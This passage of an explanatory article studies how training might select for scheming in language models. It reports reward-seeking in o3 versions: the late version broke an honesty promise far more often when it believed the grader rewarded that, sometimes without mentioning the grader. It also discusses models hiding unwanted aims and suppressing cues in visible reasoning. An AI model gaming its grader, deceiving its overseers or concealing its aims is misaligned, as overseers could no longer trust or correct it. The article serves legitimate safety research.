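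The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions from 2025, and the model came to use the 2025 policy 81% of the time. After a second round with questions from 2026, it used the 2026 policy 96% of the time, up from 5% in the original mixture. Throughout, the model answered none of the questions labelled 2027, although they were no harder than the others. The experiment shows that training can repeatedly select a policy that works on the training tasks and fails on the next ones. But the researchers planted all three policies, so it does not show how such a policy would arise.

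Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that ordinary policy gradient favours the more common of two equally rewarded policies. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between them stays the same. In the first round, for example, the researchers planted the 2025 and 2026 policies in a ratio of three to one. Both policies answered the questions from 2025, but afterwards the 2025 policy was at least four times as common.

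This could matter for scheming, because a successful schemer earns the same reward in training as a model that is honestly trying to help. Whichever behaviour is more common at the start, ordinary policy gradient should increase its lead over the other for as long as the model also produces lower-reward responses. The research group Geodesic calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

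### Where robots and large models differ

Selection kept or discarded whole robot genomes, while training adjusts a single model. This difference is smaller than it seems, because a model's possible responses to a prompt form a kind of population. But those responses share the same weights, so rewarding one changes the probability of others, whereas one robot's success leaves the other genomes unchanged. Evolution can also cross a gap through a large mutation, which gradient descent cannot do. A large model may therefore be unable to follow a route that was open to the robots.

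The robots that responded to light could evolve, and as they became less attracted to it, the pressure to turn lights off probably fell. A program that grades a model's responses usually stays the same during training, so it becomes no harder to mislead when the model misleads it. The pressure to mislead it can then continue without weakening, as it did for Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent until its teammates could learn again. Developers may improve the grader between training runs, but this is much slower than the robots' evolution, which happened every generation.

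A large model also starts with what it learned in pretraining rather than with random weights. Its pretraining text includes explanations of how AI training works and examples of deception, so scheming might start well above one in a million. If it started at one in a hundred, the replicator equation with the same advantage would bring it to 10% in 24 steps instead of 116. But pretraining may also make honest cooperation so common that scheming starts at a large disadvantage. Nobody has measured these starting shares, so the equation cannot predict when scheming would appear.

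The number of weights could help or hinder scheming. Each robot had 33, and changing one could be enough to turn its light off at the food. No single weight change is known to produce scheming, which requires a long-term goal, an understanding of training and the ability to plan, all working together. A large model's billions of weights may provide more ways around an obstacle, as in Carlsmith's comparison with the evolution of eyes, but they may equally provide more ways to earn the reward honestly.

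Finally, the robots went dark by reflex, and doing so benefited them within the same one-minute trial. A scheming model would behave well because of something it expected to gain after training, so it would need to represent that future and connect it to its present behaviour. It could also change its behaviour without any change in its weights, by working out whether it was still in training.

### Hiding a cue without having a hidden aim

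The robots reduced a cue without having any aim to hide. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 helps to explain how training could have the same effect on a language model. Soubki and colleagues showed that the change in the average level of any trait during one training update is

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* × Δ*s*]

Here *s* measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and *ω* is the response's new probability divided by its old one. The first term is the covariance between the two, which is positive if responses with more of the trait become more likely. Suppose that 40% of a model's responses agree with a hint from the user. If an update makes each of these 1.15 times as likely and the rest 0.9 times as likely, the share of agreeing responses rises to 46%, and the covariance is 0.06.

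The second term is zero for traits that researchers can identify from the response alone, because the same words show the same trait whatever the weights are. It can be nonzero for traits inside the network, because an update can change how the model represents something without changing its response.

A trait can spread in this way even if developers never meant to reward it. Soubki and colleagues gave a small model arithmetic questions with four possible answers, along with a hint that another person had suggested one of them. They rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. Following the hint had often led to a correct answer in training, so rewarding correct answers also reinforced following the hint.

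A cue that lowers the reward should fade in training, just as a cue that lowers fitness should fade in evolution. Suppose a model sometimes mentions an aim its developers don't want, and training penalises those responses. The model could lose the aim or merely stop mentioning it. If both changes produced the same responses throughout training, they would earn the same reward, so the reward could not favour either one. For this reason, Puria (2026) argues in *Puria's Shortform* that researchers should say whether they expect a training method to change a model's actions or its motivations.

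The robot experiments suggest that training is more likely to make a model hide an unwanted aim than give it up when the aim helps the model do well on its tasks. A robot could have stopped revealing the food by leaving it, but it would have lost points, so selection favoured staying there with its light off. Similarly, a model that keeps a helpful but unwanted aim and hides it will get more reward than one that gives it up.

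Some evidence suggests that penalising what a model writes in its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Like the robots' dimming, this would show only that training had suppressed a cue. Researchers would need other evidence to conclude that the model had a hidden aim.

### Does reward-seeking grow during training?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for such evidence by changing what a model believed about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests often cannot detect reward-seeking, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that follows the developers' intentions.

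The researchers therefore took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

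| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader preferred. It was also more honest than the early version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so testing only that condition would have suggested that training had improved it.

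Two versions cannot show whether the change was gradual. Højmark and colleagues also tested a series of versions on 14 coding tasks, using harmless preferences such as which quotation marks to use. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers during the run, while their choices between other parties changed little. The strength of this tendency varied between tasks, and as with the robots, an average could hide sudden changes in individual cases.

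In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 discussed the grader in their written reasoning in 30–32% of cases but acted on its supposed preferences in 39–42%. In at least some cases, therefore, they acted on those preferences without mentioning the grader.

A model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might do so to protect some other goal until training ends, which is one kind of scheming. Højmark and colleagues' measure deliberately covers both. Their results therefore show that a disposition needed for this kind of scheming can grow during training, but they don't show that o3 had a hidden long-term aim.

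### Would more varied training favour reward-seeking?

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, offers a possible reason for such growth. It presents a mathematical model, close to the replicator equation, in which an AI can approach each task either by reasoning about what earns reward or by using a method specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually earn full reward. If reasoning about reward works better at first, it spreads, but only until the task-specific method catches up.

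If this advantage of 0.1 lasts for 50 steps, reward-seeking that begins at one in a million reaches only 0.015% before it stops growing. But reasoning about reward in one task may make such reasoning more common in others, whereas a method specific to one task is less useful elsewhere. If this transfer makes reward-seeking spread three times as fast, it reaches 77% in the same 50 steps. The essay therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it is very rare at the start.

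The prediction depends on two uncertain assumptions, that reward-seeking has an initial advantage on average and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as other methods do. One reader objected that reasoning about reward also takes effort. If the AI still needs the task-specific skill, it may do better to improve that skill directly.

Testing such assumptions requires measurements from real training runs. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* that its main priority was now to learn whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a method that breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it. They verified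 the method on different models and reinforcement learning set-ups. Using it to compare the same model trained on few tasks and on many could help show whether task variety favours reward-seeking.
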